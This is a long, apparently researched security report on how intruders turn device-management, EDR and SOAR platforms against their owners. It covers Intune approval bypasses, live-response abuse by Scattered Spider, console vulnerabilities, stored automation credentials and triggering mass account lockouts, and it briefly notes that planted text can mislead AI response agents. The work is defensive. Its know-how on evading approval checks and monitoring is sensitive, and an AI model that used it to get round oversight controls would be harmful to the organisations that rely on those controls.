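*Multi Admin Approval in Intune* (Reinhard, 2026) warns against protecting only the wipe command. An attacker who cannot wipe devices may retire them instead or send them a malicious script. Scripts are the more serious gap, because one that runs as SYSTEM can destroy a computer's files without the wipe command.

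At the time of the attack, approval applied only when a person was logged in, so a program using its own credential could order a wipe without it. Microsoft's March advice said that approval covered actions through Intune's programming interfaces, but this was true only when the program acted for a logged-in administrator. Companies that followed CISA's alert that month would have had good reason to think that programs could no longer order a wipe without approval.

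Microsoft closed this gap in June 2026. According to its developer instructions, a program that tries to change something protected now receives an error. It must then submit a reason, wait for a human administrator to approve the change, and send the request again. Programs cannot approve any request, including their own.

The change soon broke software that companies rely on. Patch My PC, whose product updates applications through Intune, found that its updates failed wherever a customer required approval for application changes. It advises customers to use a new setting that exempts named programs from approval. The company has an obvious interest in that advice, but it reasonably argues that computers will stay unpatched for longer if someone has to approve every routine update.

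A second administrator has to approve each exemption, but the program can then make that kind of change without further approval. *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls* (Reinhard, 2026) calls every exempt program a bypass and recommends guarding its credential like a privileged account's. An exemption for application changes does not let a patching tool wipe devices directly, but someone who stole the tool's credential could send a destructive program to every computer as an application update, much as Kaseya's attackers did with their false hot-fix.

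### Ways round the second administrator

Approval fails if an intruder controls two accounts, one of them in the approver group, because the intruder can submit a request with one and approve it with the other. Taking over both is easier if the two administrators use the same kind of weak login or work on the same infected machine. Perez advises choosing two or three approvers who do not run Intune day to day, which makes it less likely that one break-in compromises both accounts.

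The approver also has to check the request. Intune sends no notification when a request arrives, so Microsoft suggests that administrators with urgent requests contact an approver directly. An intruder who controls a colleague's account can do the same, with a plausible story about returning leased laptops. Calling the colleague on a known number would expose many such requests, but an approver who handles dozens of routine changes a week may stop calling. Companies could reduce this risk by requiring approval for fewer kinds of change, though that would leave more kinds unprotected.

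A compromised Global Administrator account is harder to defend against, and Reinhard's April article is inconsistent about whether requiring approval for wipes would help. It says that approval "would have stopped that attack dead in its tracks", but later says that approval offers no protection against a compromised Global Administrator. The attackers at Stryker reportedly had such an account.

The later statement is closer to the truth. Microsoft's rule prevents Global Administrators from approving their own requests, but they can create another account, add it to the approver group and approve the request from there. The approver group is an ordinary security group in the company's account directory, outside Intune. In March, a Global Administrator could also take the simpler route of giving a program the right to wipe devices and using that program without any approval.

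Requiring approval for wipes might still have helped Stryker, because the attackers would have had to notice the rule, find the approver group and create another account. Each step would have taken time and left a record. If they had first taken over an account that could manage devices but not create administrators, the approval rule could have stopped them there. But requiring approval adds little protection at a company that gives many people the Global Administrator role.

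Microsoft's documentation is unclear about whether one administrator can delete an approval rule alone. It lists changes to approval rules among the protected actions, which suggests that deleting one needs a second person. But a company can lock itself out by requiring approval for role changes before its approvers have the right roles. In that case, Microsoft tells administrators to delete the rule and wait three to five minutes, and does not mention a second approval. If one administrator can delete the rule, so can an intruder who controls that administrator's account. A company can check by having one administrator try to delete a rule that protects nothing important.

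Waiting for approval matters less when erasing devices than for most security actions. The 2023 ransomware attack on an engineering firm gave defenders about half an hour to respond, but wiping a stolen laptop with an encrypted disk can usually wait until morning. If the attackers at Stryker had needed an honest approver between one and four in the morning, the request might have sat in the queue. Companies that use AI response agents also have to decide which actions can wait for a person's approval.

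### Rebuilding when the management tool erased the machines

A company that has to set up thousands of laptops would normally enrol them in Intune, which installs their settings, security software and applications. If technicians did this by hand and needed half an hour for each of 40,000 laptops (an assumed figure), the job would take 20,000 hours, or five weeks for a team of 100. That puts a lot of pressure on the company to turn Intune back on.

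If the company enrols its rebuilt laptops too early, the attackers may still control the management service. They could then erase the laptops again or add a script that runs on each one during set-up. People who said they were Stryker employees wrote on Reddit that the company had told them to uninstall Intune urgently. This makes sense for protecting devices that the wipe had not yet reached, but it also cuts the connection the company would use to repair them.

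Recovery therefore has to start with the accounts that control Intune. Unit 42 reported that the attack had affected Stryker's servers, workstations and Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud service for accounts and logins. Stryker brought in Microsoft to help recover the identity systems and told the investigators that it had secured existing accounts. Besides deleting the administrator account the attackers created, responders generally need to end open sessions, look for programs with unexplained rights and check who belongs to the approver groups. They can then review Intune's scripts, applications and roles before letting any rebuilt device enrol.

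On Unit 42's advice, Stryker rebuilt affected systems or restored them from backups made before the known compromise, and kept the rest off the network until they could be rebuilt or restored too. Those backups could still be compromised if the attack began earlier than the investigators found. When attackers have hidden their activity, choosing an older backup than the evidence requires is sensible, but the company then loses more of its recent work.

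Administrators may also be unable to log in, because the wipe may have erased their workstations and the phones that generate their login codes. Microsoft and Perez both recommend admitting administrators only from devices that meet company policy, which Intune normally checks. This common security rule makes the problem worse, because a company-wide wipe may leave no devices that meet the policy.

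Perez recommends keeping at least one recovery workstation out of Intune, so that a wipe cannot reach it. The credentials for emergency accounts should be in a sealed envelope in a safe, not in a password manager on an enrolled device. These accounts also need an exemption from the device rule, because the recovery workstation cannot meet it. The exemption leaves these powerful accounts with fewer protections than the others, so any use of them outside a drill or a real emergency should set off an alarm.

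Multi-admin approval can also hinder recovery, because nobody can approve the changes needed to repair Intune if the attackers have disabled the approvers' accounts. Microsoft recommends documenting an emergency path in advance and reviewing every change made through it afterwards. A company should also have emergency credentials for two people, so that it does not have to turn approval off while intruders may still be present.

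Perez recommends testing the recovery procedure at least once a year. A realistic test would start with every enrolled device unavailable, including the testers' own laptops and phones. The testers would work from paper copies of the contact list and recovery instructions.

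## Endpoint security consoles in intruders' hands

The wipe at Stryker was conspicuous and reportedly took three hours. An intruder who takes over an EDR console can work more quietly by opening the same kind of remote sessions that the security team uses, one computer at a time. The console also controls what the EDR agents block, so the intruder can weaken a company's defences before attacking.

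### What a live response session allows

An analyst opens a session in Carbon Black EDR by clicking "Go Live" on a computer's page in the console. The analyst can then browse and permanently delete the computer's files, start and stop programs, change Windows settings and copy the entire contents of its memory, which may include login secrets. According to VMware's documentation, all of these commands run as SYSTEM.

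The console's top administrators can open a session on a computer, and so can members of any team with the "Analyst" role for that computer. Companies may give that role to fairly junior staff. But if the team covers domain controllers, any member, or anyone who steals a member's login, can take over the domain.

Microsoft gives Defender customers more settings to restrict live response. An administrator has to turn the feature on, and a separate setting, which Microsoft recommends turning on, extends it to servers. A third setting allows unsigned scripts, which have no digital signature identifying their publisher. Defender checks signatures only on PowerShell scripts, not on the Bash scripts that Mac and Linux computers run. An intruder with a sufficiently privileged account can change all three settings, but a company that rarely changes them could treat any change as a warning.

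Defender also limits each user to five sessions at a time. At five minutes per computer, an intruder with one analyst's account would need almost seven days to work through 10,000 computers. Live response is therefore better suited to attacking a few valuable machines than all of them. Because Defender allows only one session per device, an intruder who opens a session first could also delay an analyst who wants to investigate the same computer. Carbon Black lets several users join one session, and VMware warns that one user can undo another's work.

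### From the help desk to the console

The best-documented intruder to use victims' EDR consoles is Scattered Spider, a criminal group that steals data for extortion and also deploys ransomware. Microsoft calls the group Octo Tempest, and the security company Mandiant calls it UNC3944. *Scattered Spider* (FBI and CISA, 2023) reports that the group used the remote-shell functions of victims' own EDR tools to run commands and raise its level of access. It does not name the tools or say how many victims were affected.

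The FBI and CISA, with partners in Australia, Canada and Britain, removed that statement without explanation when they updated the advisory in July 2025. They kept some other old methods and labelled them as historical. Investigators may have stopped seeing the group use EDR tools this way, or the agencies may have shortened the text. The official evidence dates from 2023, though Microsoft's incident responders described similar behaviour.

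The group often begins by telephone. According to the 2025 update, its callers first find out what a company's help desk requires for a password reset, then call employees and the help desk to collect that information about a particular employee. Finally, they persuade the help desk to reset the employee's password or transfer the employee's login codes to a device they control.

Resetting an employee's login can give an intruder access to the endpoint detection and response (EDR) console because many companies use single sign-on, where one login opens all of an employee's applications. Dark Reading's *Scattered Spider Pivots to SaaS Application Attacks* reports that Mandiant saw Scattered Spider use stolen credentials to enter applications behind such logins, including CrowdStrike, an EDR product, and CyberArk, which stores privileged passwords.

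The first stolen account may not have access to the console. Techzine reports that the intruders used permissions in Okta, a single sign-on service, to assign compromised accounts to more applications. Okta's portal also showed them which tools the company used. An account assigned to the EDR console this way may get only a basic role, so a company can still limit the damage by letting few people open live response sessions.

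In 2023, the group also added its own identity provider, a service that verifies users' identities, to victims' single sign-on systems. The group could then log in as any employee, even after the employee's password had changed. If responders had only reset the security team's passwords, the intruders could still have logged back in to the console using the same accounts.

Physical security keys do not help if someone can talk an employee or the help desk into removing them. Microsoft reported in 2023 that the group calls employees and persuades them to remove their keys, and that in some cases it used a manager's compromised account to approve its own password-reset requests. Help-desk staff should therefore phone the manager on a known number instead of relying on an approval in the company's systems.

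Microsoft advises companies not to let help-desk administrators manage the accounts of Global Administrators. The same restriction makes sense for the accounts of anyone who can open live response sessions on a domain controller.

### How intruders made an EDR product allow ransomware

Microsoft's *Octo Tempest Ransomware & Extortion* describes an attack on one customer in which Octo Tempest used the EDR console and the device management service together. The intruders already had personal information about a highly privileged user, probably from an earlier break-in. They used it to convince the help desk to remove the user's second login factor, then reset the password and registered a factor of their own.

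They searched the company's documents and email for information about its VPN, which staff use to connect to the internal network from outside. Once connected, they found credentials for the EDR product, logged in to its console and changed the settings to let a known ransomware program run. The EDR product raised alerts, but the company did not deal with them, which Microsoft blames on a lack of oversight of the platform. The intruders then used the company's device management system to send the ransomware to every computer.

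The intruders used device management to deliver the ransomware across the company faster than they could have with live response, and the changed EDR settings made the agents less likely to stop it. Microsoft says the group has also used device management to alter security settings. In this case, however, the intruders used the EDR console to allow the ransomware before they delivered it, when there was still time to stop the attack. A company that monitored only device management might not have noticed the attack until the ransomware was already on its way.

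The ransomware encrypted computers that lacked sufficient protection. Microsoft says Defender blocked it on the computers that had Defender, but does not name the product whose settings the intruders changed. If that was another vendor's product, the attack illustrates a benefit of having some protection that the main console does not control. However, a second product also has to be maintained, and it gives intruders another set of administrators to target.

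Microsoft's 2023 account shows that this customer's experience was part of a pattern. The group took over security employees' accounts and used them to turn off protection, allow malicious tools and install RMM software. It also used EDR and device management tools to steal files, including some that contained passwords.

To keep the security team from noticing, the group set up rules in employees' mailboxes that deleted emails from security vendors. A company that relies on email to learn about new exclusions may therefore never see the warning. It would be safer to send such alerts to a separate system as well, and to people who do not administer the EDR product.

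### Flaws in the console software

An intruder may not need to deceive anyone if the console itself has a flaw. Trend Micro sells an endpoint security product called Apex One, which customers can run on their own server or use as a hosted service. In August 2025, the company disclosed two nearly identical flaws in the self-hosted console, CVE-2025-54948 and CVE-2025-54987 (Trend Micro, 2025). An attacker who could reach the console over the network could upload code and run commands on the server without logging in.

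Trend Micro had seen at least one attempt to exploit one of two flaws in Apex One, but did not say whether it succeeded. CISA had added CVE-2025-54948 to its list of exploited flaws by 19 August 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Trend Micro Apex One flaws exploted in the wild (CVE-2025-54948, CVE-2025-54987)* (2025).

Zero Day Initiative's *Trend Micro Apex One Console Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) specifies that code run through the flaw ran as IUSR, an account that Windows web servers use for anonymous visitors. IUSR normally has far fewer rights than SYSTEM, so an attacker would not immediately have had full control of the server and might have needed another step to command the agents.

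Trend Micro protected its hosted customers on 31 July. Customers with their own servers got a temporary tool on 5 August and a permanent patch ten days later. The tool blocked the known exploits but also disabled remote installation of agents from the console, so administrators had to install them another way until the patch arrived. Trend Micro also suggested limiting which network addresses could reach the console. That would keep out attackers on the open internet, but might not stop an intruder who had connected through the customer's VPN, as in the attack Microsoft described.

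In February 2026, Trend Micro patched two more flaws in the Apex One console, at least one of which could let a remote attacker upload and run code (Underhill, 2026, *Trend Micro Patches Critical Apex One RCE Flaws*). In May, the company disclosed CVE-2026-34926, a flaw that could let an attacker control what the server sent to the agents.

According to Trend Micro, an attacker could change an important table on the Apex One server to insert malicious code, which the server would then deploy to agents. The flaw affected only servers that customers ran themselves. Trend Micro had seen at least one attempt to exploit it, and NIST's *CVE-2026-34926* (2026) shows that by 22 May CISA had listed the flaw as exploited. But Trend Micro did not say in its notice whether any malicious code reached an agent, so the attempt is evidence that attackers were interested in this route, but not proof that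 they used it to infect a company's computers.

To exploit the May flaw, an attacker needed access to the server and administrator credentials for it. This helps explain why SecurityWeek's *TrendAI Patches Apex One Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* describes the flaw as only medium severity. But a company with thousands of agents has reason to treat it as urgent, because an attacker who controlled one server might be able to run code on all of the company's computers. That attacker could be an employee who maintains the Windows server but has no role in the Apex One console.

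Trend Micro credited its own incident response team with reporting the May flaw, and credited the team and an outside researcher with reporting CVE-2025-54948. The team may have found both flaws while investigating break-ins at customers, but the company did not say so.

The May notice also covered seven flaws in the agents. An attacker who could already run low-privileged code on a computer could use them to gain higher privileges there. Hosted customers also needed updated agents because, although Trend Micro ran their server, the agents were on their own computers.

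### When intruders bring their own response tool

Intruders can also install an incident-response tool of their own. Sophos' *Velociraptor incident response tool abused for remote access* describes a break-in in August 2025 in which intruders installed Velociraptor, a free tool that investigators use to collect evidence from computers and run commands on them. The installed copy connected to the intruders' own server.

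The intruders used Velociraptor to download Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and start it with an option that allows remote access. That option triggered an alert from Sophos's monitoring service. The customer isolated the computer on the analysts' advice, which Sophos believes prevented a likely ransomware attack.

Velociraptor is legitimate software, like the EDR products that Scattered Spider used, but this break-in left different evidence. The intruders had to download an installer, add a new program to the computer and connect it to an unfamiliar server, and defenders could find traces of each step on the computer or the network. An EDR agent can also record the programs that Velociraptor starts, as Sophos's monitoring did in this case. But the victim's console would not list the intruders' remote session, because they ran it from their own server.

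An intruder who takes over the victim's console has much less to install. The EDR agent is already on the victim's computers, it normally connects to the same server, and administrators expect it to run commands as SYSTEM. Network monitoring may show nothing unusual. The best evidence is in the console's records, which may identify the account used, the computers affected and the exact commands.

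Sophos advises companies to investigate unauthorised use of Velociraptor as a possible sign that a ransomware attack is coming. A company that never uses the tool can treat any copy as suspicious, but one whose investigators use it has to check which server each copy connects to, as with rogue ScreenConnect clients. These checks would not reveal misuse of the company's own EDR console.

Attackers can combine the two methods, as Scattered Spider did when it used captured security tools to install RMM software. Responders who find an unexplained remote-access program should therefore check whether the EDR console or device management service delivered it. If they only remove the program, the intruder may be able to reinstall it from the console.

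### What the console records

Security teams routinely open remote sessions, upload scripts and add exclusions. An unusual entry in the console's records is therefore a reason to ask questions, and the easiest person to ask is the employee whose account appears there.

Defender shows who opened each live response session, when it began and how long it lasted. The session's command log records each command with its duration, status, input and output. Carbon Black offers an archive of each session's commands and downloaded files. If an analyst does not recognise a session under their name, the archive may show which files the intruder took and which programs they ran.

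The security team should ask the analyst by phone or in person. Scattered Spider searches victims' email, Slack and Teams for discussion of the break-in, and often joins the calls where defenders plan their response. Microsoft has seen the group record and transcribe such calls, and recommends a separate communication channel. The channel needs to be ready before an attack, with a login that does not depend on the company's single sign-on.

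Script uploads can give an earlier warning, because Defender users must upload a script to the shared library before running it through live response. Users can also overwrite an existing file with the same name, so a company needs to watch for changed scripts as well as new ones. Otherwise, an employee might unknowingly run a familiar script that an intruder has replaced.

Companies may also misunderstand who can upload these scripts. Uploading a file during a live response session requires permission to manage security settings, but Microsoft says that uploading one through the separate library page does not. An administrator who withholds this permission to control the scripts should test whether those users can still upload them through the library page.

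Exclusions, which tell a security product to ignore certain files or activity, deserve quick attention, as do rules that allow a particular file to run, like the one the intruders added before deploying ransomware at Microsoft's customer. Microsoft advises investigators to look for recent changes to both and to review who has access to the EDR product. It also suggests extra restrictions on changing the lists of allowed files and on using live response, even for people with a security role. A company could require a second person to approve new exclusions, since most are less urgent than isolating an infected computer.

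Microsoft's advice also covers offboarding scripts, which remove computers from the EDR product's control. Administrators use them when they retire a computer or change vendors, so a script newly generated for neither reason is suspicious. Removed agents can be hard to notice because a computer that has stopped reporting may be switched off. Comparing the EDR product's list of active computers with the device management list helps find those that are still in use but no longer have a working agent.

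These records are more useful alongside those from the help desk and the login system. For example, an analyst might open a session on a domain controller at 11 p.m. for a good reason, but the session is much more suspicious if the help desk reset that analyst's password at 10:30 and the login came from a new device. In many companies different teams keep the three sets of records, so nobody sees the whole sequence until after the attack.

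### Keeping logs out of the administrators' reach

Whoever controls the console may also be able to remove evidence from it. Carbon Black's server keeps copies of files transferred during live response for a time after each session, but VMware's documentation describes a command that deletes them. Administrators may need this command to remove sensitive material or live malware, but an intruder with the same access could use it to hide which files they had taken.

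When customers run their own console, an intruder with administrator rights on the server may also be able to alter the logs stored there. The May 2026 Apex One flaw involved changing a table on the server directly. The console might not record such a change as an action by a named administrator, although Trend Micro did not address this in its notice.

An earlier attack on Mitsubishi Electric apparently began with a flaw in Trend Micro's OfficeScan security software, according to SecurityWeek's *Trend Micro OfficeScan Flaw Apparently Exploited in Mitsubishi Electric Hack*. Ikeda's *Data Breach at Mitsubishi Electric Caused by Zero-Day Vulnerability in Antivirus Software* reports that the intruders deleted log files. The company discovered the break-in in June 2019 and took more than six months to disclose it.

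A company should copy the console's logs to a separate system as soon as possible after each event. That system should accept new entries but prevent anyone from changing or deleting existing ones for a fixed period. A nightly copy would be too late if an intruder opened a session in the afternoon and deleted the evidence before the copy ran.

The console's administrators should have no control over the separate log system. The accounts that can change its settings need a login independent of the company's single sign-on, even if different people hold them, because Scattered Spider's false identity provider let the group log in as any employee. The credential that the console uses to send logs should only be able to add entries, because an intruder who takes over the console may find it.

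Companies also need to check that the copy is complete. Microsoft warns that MachineActions, a programming interface that other software can use to retrieve response actions, omits live response actions started from a device's page. A company that built its archive only from MachineActions would miss sessions an intruder opened by hand in the console. The security team can test for this by opening a session on a spare computer, running a harmless command and looking for both events in the archive.

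An intruder may still be able to stop the console from sending new logs. The separate system should raise an alarm if logs stop arriving, and the alarm should go to someone who can act on it without using the EDR console. That person also needs a way to disable the console's administrator accounts at any hour.

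## SOAR platforms and the credentials they store

A SOAR platform controls many products and needs a credential for each, whereas an EDR console controls only one product. Splunk, a Cisco subsidiary, sells a SOAR platform that operates other tools through add-ons called connectors. In August 2026, it fixed flaws in 14 of its connectors (Splunk, 2026), including those for Active Directory, Amazon's cloud accounts, CrowdStrike's EDR product, RSA's login tokens and Zoom.

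### From a phishing email to an isolated laptop

Suppose an employee types a password into a fake login page, realises the mistake and reports the email. The report triggers a playbook that deletes the phishing emails, isolates affected computers, opens a ticket and disables the employee's account. *SOAR Playbooks*, a collection of sample code, includes a playbook that takes the first three of these steps.

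| Step | Credential | Where the company keeps it | What else it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the reported email and delete copies from other mailboxes | API token for the email service | SOAR platform's database | Reading or deleting anyone's email |
| Check the link with a scanning service | API token for that service | SOAR platform's database | Reading earlier submissions, which may include confidential files |
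| Disable the employee's Active Directory account | Service account password | Password vault, which the platform opens with a login of its own | Re-enabling accounts and, if the company granted broad rights, resetting other people's passwords |
| End the employee's cloud sessions | API token for the single sign-on service | SOAR platform's database | Ending anyone's sessions and, with broad rights, removing their login factors |
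| Isolate the laptop | API token for the EDR console | SOAR platform's database | Isolating or releasing any computer, and running scripts if the token covers live response |
| Open a ticket | Service account password | A script that predates the platform | Reading other tickets, some of which contain passwords |

The email token needs access to every mailbox only to delete the copies, since reading the report requires access to just one. The company could use a separate token for each task, so that a thief who stole the one for reading reports could read only reported emails. This would not help against someone who took over the platform, because it would store both tokens in the same database.

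Platforms usually encrypt their stored credentials, which protects the credentials in a stolen backup if the key is stored elsewhere. But the platform has to decrypt a credential to use it, and an intruder who can run code as the platform can generally decrypt it too. If the Active Directory password is moved to a vault, the vault can record each time the password is retrieved, refuse requests from other servers and change the password regularly. However, the platform still needs a way to log in to the vault.

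An intruder may not need to see these credentials, because anyone who can edit and run playbooks can make the platform use them. Project-Lost's *Cortex XSOAR*, a set of notes on how attackers could misuse Palo Alto Networks' SOAR product, describes altering a playbook so that it runs malicious commands on large numbers of computers. This is a simulation rather than a real incident, but it uses only the product's own functions.

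Companies that follow a vendor's instructions may still grant too much access. Vulners' *PT-2025-4607 · Splunk · Splunk App For Soar* lists a weakness caused by an add-on's documentation, which had recommended a capability called "admin all objects".

### A password in a script: Uber, September 2022

Many companies automate tasks with scripts before they buy a SOAR platform, and the scripts often stay in use. In *How Poorly Secured Service Accounts Lead to Breaches*, Evans lists passwords written into scripts as a form of careless storage, along with passwords kept in spreadsheets, emails and shared drives. The best-known example is the break-in at Uber, although Uber has confirmed only part of the story.

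According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's personal device. Each time the attacker tried to log in, the contractor received a request for approval, and eventually the contractor accepted one. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts, which gave access to tools including Slack and Google's office software. The attacker also announced the break-in to the whole company on Slack.

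Uber said it had found no sign that the attacker reached the systems that run its apps or the databases of customers' payment details and trips. The attacker downloaded some Slack messages and accessed or downloaded invoice information from a finance tool. Uber was still investigating when it published these findings.

The intruder gave more detail in a post quoted in The Stack's *Uber hacker claims access to its AWS, SentinelOne, GDrive, Duo and more*, claiming to have found PowerShell scripts on an internal network share. One script supposedly contained an administrator's username and password for Thycotic, Uber's vault for privileged credentials. The intruder claimed that this login gave access to Uber's login services and its Amazon and Google accounts, and shared screenshots that included the console of SentinelOne, an EDR product.

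Uber's statement does not mention a script, Thycotic or SentinelOne. Cybersecurity Dive noted that Uber had not explained how the attacker got from the contractor's account to the others. A password in a script would explain it. Uber also replaced the keys to many internal services, but it would have had good reason to do that after any serious break-in. GitGuardian's *Uber Breach 2022* presents the whole chain as fact and illustrates it with a private message from the intruder.

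The screenshots are better evidence that the intruder saw the security tools than of how the intruder gained access to them. A researcher quoted by The Stack worried that the EDR product could let the intruder open remote sessions on employees' computers, but neither Uber nor The Stack reported that this had happened.

If the intruder's story is true, the vault made matters worse, because one password opened everything in it. A script doesn't need administrator access to a vault to fetch a password. Its vault account should be able to retrieve only the password the script needs, and only from the server where the script runs. A thief who found the script on a network share would then get much less.

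### Flaws in the platform

Attackers may also reach stored credentials through a flaw in the SOAR product. A second August notice from Splunk (2026) describes 15 flaws in the platform itself. The most serious was in the automation broker, which connects the platform to systems inside a customer's network. The broker identified requests from its own server by an address in the request, but the sender could write any address there. An attacker with no login could use this to run code on the SOAR server, although Splunk rated the attack as difficult.

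Another flaw affected customers who had followed the usual advice to move their credentials to a vault. When the platform connected to a CyberArk vault, it did not check by default that the server was genuine, so someone who could intercept the traffic could read or change it. After upgrading, an administrator still has to turn the check on for existing connections.

Users of the Splunk platform could exploit some of the other flaws. Anyone with a valid account could recover other people's session tokens by searching records of playbook runs. The platform hid the tokens in search results but still let users filter by them, who could then work out their values. The Active Directory connector could write credentials in plain text to a debug log that stayed on the server, and several other connectors displayed passwords on screen.

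Two connectors also had actions wrongly labelled as read-only. Splunk offers a safe mode for playbooks that should not change anything, but one of the mislabelled actions, a network scan, could run commands on the target. A company that let junior staff run only safe-mode playbooks would have given them more power than it intended.

In November, Splunk fixed another 59 flaws specific to its SOAR product and rated two of them critical, according to Security NEXT's *「Splunk SOAR」に複数のRCE脆弱性* (2026). The worse of the two scored 9.9 out of 10. CESNET's *Splunk fixes over 300 vulnerabilities in its products* explains that an attacker with permission to edit apps and containers (the platform's case files) and to run playbooks could use it to run code as the account that runs the platform. An intruder who had stolen a playbook developer's login could already misuse the connected tools, but the flaw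 could also give them access to the server and any credentials the platform can decrypt.

A product with a long list of published flaws may be no worse than its competitors, because a vendor that looked less hard would have published fewer. Splunk credits one of its own employees with finding five of the 15 flaws in the platform that it published in August. Customers still have to install the fixes, which required version 8.5.0 in June, 8.6.0 in August and 8.8.0 in November. eSecurity Planet's *Splunk Patches Three Critical 9.9 Flaws and Two RCEs* (2026) lists SOAR updates in October too. Each upgrade may break a playbook that the customer relies on during an attack, so administrators have a reason to put it off.

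Splunk's August notices report no attacks using these flaws. As of early September 2026, none of the 12 published flaws in Palo Alto Networks' SOAR product was in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, according to *Palo Alto Networks Cortex XSOAR Vulnerabilities*, although one had a public exploit.

In September 2026, however, *Critical Orkes Conductor Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were exploiting similar software. They were using a flaw in Orkes Conductor, a general workflow engine, to run code without logging in. Attackers have shown less interest in SOAR platforms so far, possibly because most of the Splunk flaws require a login and many companies keep their SOAR platform off the open internet.

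### Logging in to an infected machine

A playbook may log in to a suspicious laptop to collect files or a list of running programs. An intruder is most likely to be on a laptop like this, and may be able to steal the credential when the playbook logs in. An intruder who wants a more powerful account could even set off an alert on purpose to make the playbook log in.

*Mitigating Service Account Credential Theft*, a paper published by the security company Rapid7 in 2014, gives the example of a backup service that logs in to every workstation with a privileged account. An attacker who has compromised one workstation can steal the service's credentials during the login. Network monitoring and vulnerability scanning products have similar problems. Moore, who wrote the paper with researchers from Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, called this an "elephant in the room" because practitioners tacitly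 understood that their security tools could help an attacker.

How much the intruder can steal depends on how the automation logs in. An interactive login, such as a remote desktop session opened with a password, is usually the worst choice because Windows keeps the account's credentials in memory. An intruder with full control of the laptop can extract them and use them elsewhere. Evans recommends barring service accounts from interactive logins.

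A network login, which runs a command without opening a desktop, normally leaves less behind, but the risk depends on the protocol. With NTLM, an older Windows protocol, the laptop receives an answer calculated from the account's password. The intruder can try to guess the password from that answer, or pass the answer to another server and log in there. With Kerberos, the newer protocol, the automation presents a ticket issued only for that laptop. The ticket is little use on other machines unless an administrator has turned on delegation, which lets a machine act elsewhere on behalf of the accounts that log in to it. A company should therefore block NTLM and delegation for its automation accounts.

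On Linux machines, the automation can log in with an SSH key. It signs a message with the private key and never sends that key to the other machine, whereas an infected machine can record a password sent to it.

The playbook can also collect the files through the EDR console instead of logging in to the laptop. The EDR agent on the laptop already has the rights it needs, so no privileged credential has to reach the infected machine. But the SOAR platform then needs a token that covers live response, and anyone who stole that token could run scripts on every computer. For most companies this is probably still the better choice, because it's easier to protect one server than every laptop that might get infected.

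Intruders can also attack a service account without waiting for it to log in. In Kerberoasting, an intruder with any ordinary account requests a Kerberos ticket to a service, then tries to guess the service account's password from the encrypted ticket. In April 2024, Evans's employer, the security company ReliaQuest, responded to an attack in which intruders compromised more than 20 accounts this way. They used one of these, a service account with domain administrator rights, to copy the domain's account database, and later put ransomware on hundreds of computers.

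Windows can defend against this by managing a service account's password itself. It generates passwords of up to 240 characters and changes them every 30 days, which makes guessing them impractical. A SOAR platform that runs on Linux or in the vendor's cloud may not be able to use such an account, and the company then has to choose a long random password and change it regularly. Microsoft (2024) also planned to disable by default RC4, an outdated form of encryption that makes guessing faster, but warned that weak passwords remain vulnerable with other encryption.

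### Why no SOAR-led intrusion is public

No public report appears to describe an intrusion in which the attacker mainly used a SOAR account. Reports do describe such intrusions through remote management, device management and EDR tools, so the lack of SOAR cases is some evidence that attackers have used SOAR platforms less often. If ransomware groups routinely deployed ransomware through playbooks, incident responders would probably have reported it by now.

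Other explanations are less reassuring. An intruder who already controls the domain has little need for the SOAR platform. Far fewer companies have SOAR than EDR, and attackers tend to learn the tools they encounter most often. CISA's list can't settle the question either, because it records exploited flaws, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen token doesn't need to exploit a flaw.

Investigators may also have seen such attacks without identifying them. When a SOAR platform disables an account, the identity system records the service account the platform used, so a report might mention only "a compromised service account". Compromised service accounts were involved in 85% of a sample of break-ins that ReliaQuest handled between January and July 2024, up from 71% a year earlier. Evans, who reports these figures, does not give the sample size or say how many of the accounts belonged to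 security automation, though even one SOAR account among them would change the public record.

A company can make its records clearer by giving the platform a separate service account for each connected system and using those accounts for nothing else. It can then compare the commands each system received with the playbooks that ran. If the EDR console shows that the SOAR account isolated a laptop when no playbook was running, someone else may have the token.

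### Provoking a response without credentials

An attacker can also make a SOAR platform do damage without stealing anything. Fixed rules act on evidence, some of which outsiders can create. For example, the alert in D3 Security's *Defending Against Valid Account Threats with Smart SOAR* reports a suspicious login attempt with its source address and username, and anyone who can reach a login page can type in someone else's username.

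Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and a rule that disables an account after 10 failed logins in 10 minutes, until an analyst restores it. An attacker without any valid password can work out the usernames from the company's email format and send 10 wrong passwords a second, spread over many source addresses. That disables one account a second, and all 2,000 in about 33 minutes. At three minutes each, checking and restoring them takes analysts 100 hours.

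An ordinary lockout that ends automatically after 15 minutes does less harm. To keep everyone out, the attacker would have to repeat all 20,000 attempts every 15 minutes, or about 22 a second, and employees could log in again soon after the attack stopped. Some login services also count failures from familiar and unfamiliar locations separately, so a stranger's wrong passwords don't lock out an employee who logs in from a familiar one. A SOAR rule that disables the account outright removes both protections.

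Attackers can get innocent addresses blocked too. Faking the source of an ordinary internet connection is hard because the replies go to the real owner of the address. But many websites sit behind another server that passes on the visitor's address as text. If the website trusts an address that the visitor wrote, an attacker can send hostile requests that seem to come from a customer or supplier, and a playbook may block that company at the firewall. Splunk's broker had a similar flaw because it trusted an address supplied by the sender. An attacker can also get people blocked without faking an address, by sending requests through a mobile network where thousands of people share one address. Blocking that address cuts off all of them.

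These attacks work because the rule runs exactly as written. An AI agent reading the same alert might notice that 2,000 simultaneous suspects are unlikely, but planted text can mislead the agent in ways that do not affect a fixed rule.

### Protected lists, hourly limits and their cost

The simplest improvement is to require evidence that is harder to fake. D3 Security's playbook checks whether the login succeeded and came from an unexpected location. An outsider cannot log in without the password, so wrong guesses alone would not meet that test. The disadvantage is that the platform does not respond until an intruder has already logged in.

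Companies also keep lists of accounts, computers and addresses that automation must not act on, which might include domain controllers, emergency accounts, the payroll provider and the accounts that run production systems. In the lockout example, such a list would keep these working, but the automation would also not act against an intruder who took over a listed account. Many companies would have listed the default domain administrator account, which Defender had to block in the 2023 attack on a medical research lab. It may be better to exempt such accounts only from rules that rely on weak evidence, such as failed logins. The list also needs protection, because an intruder who read it would learn which accounts are worth stealing.

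A limit on actions per hour caps the damage from a bad rule or false evidence. If the company in the example let the platform disable no more than 20 accounts an hour, one analyst could restore them as fast as the attacker could get them disabled. When the platform reached the limit, it would stop automatically disabling accounts and alert a person.

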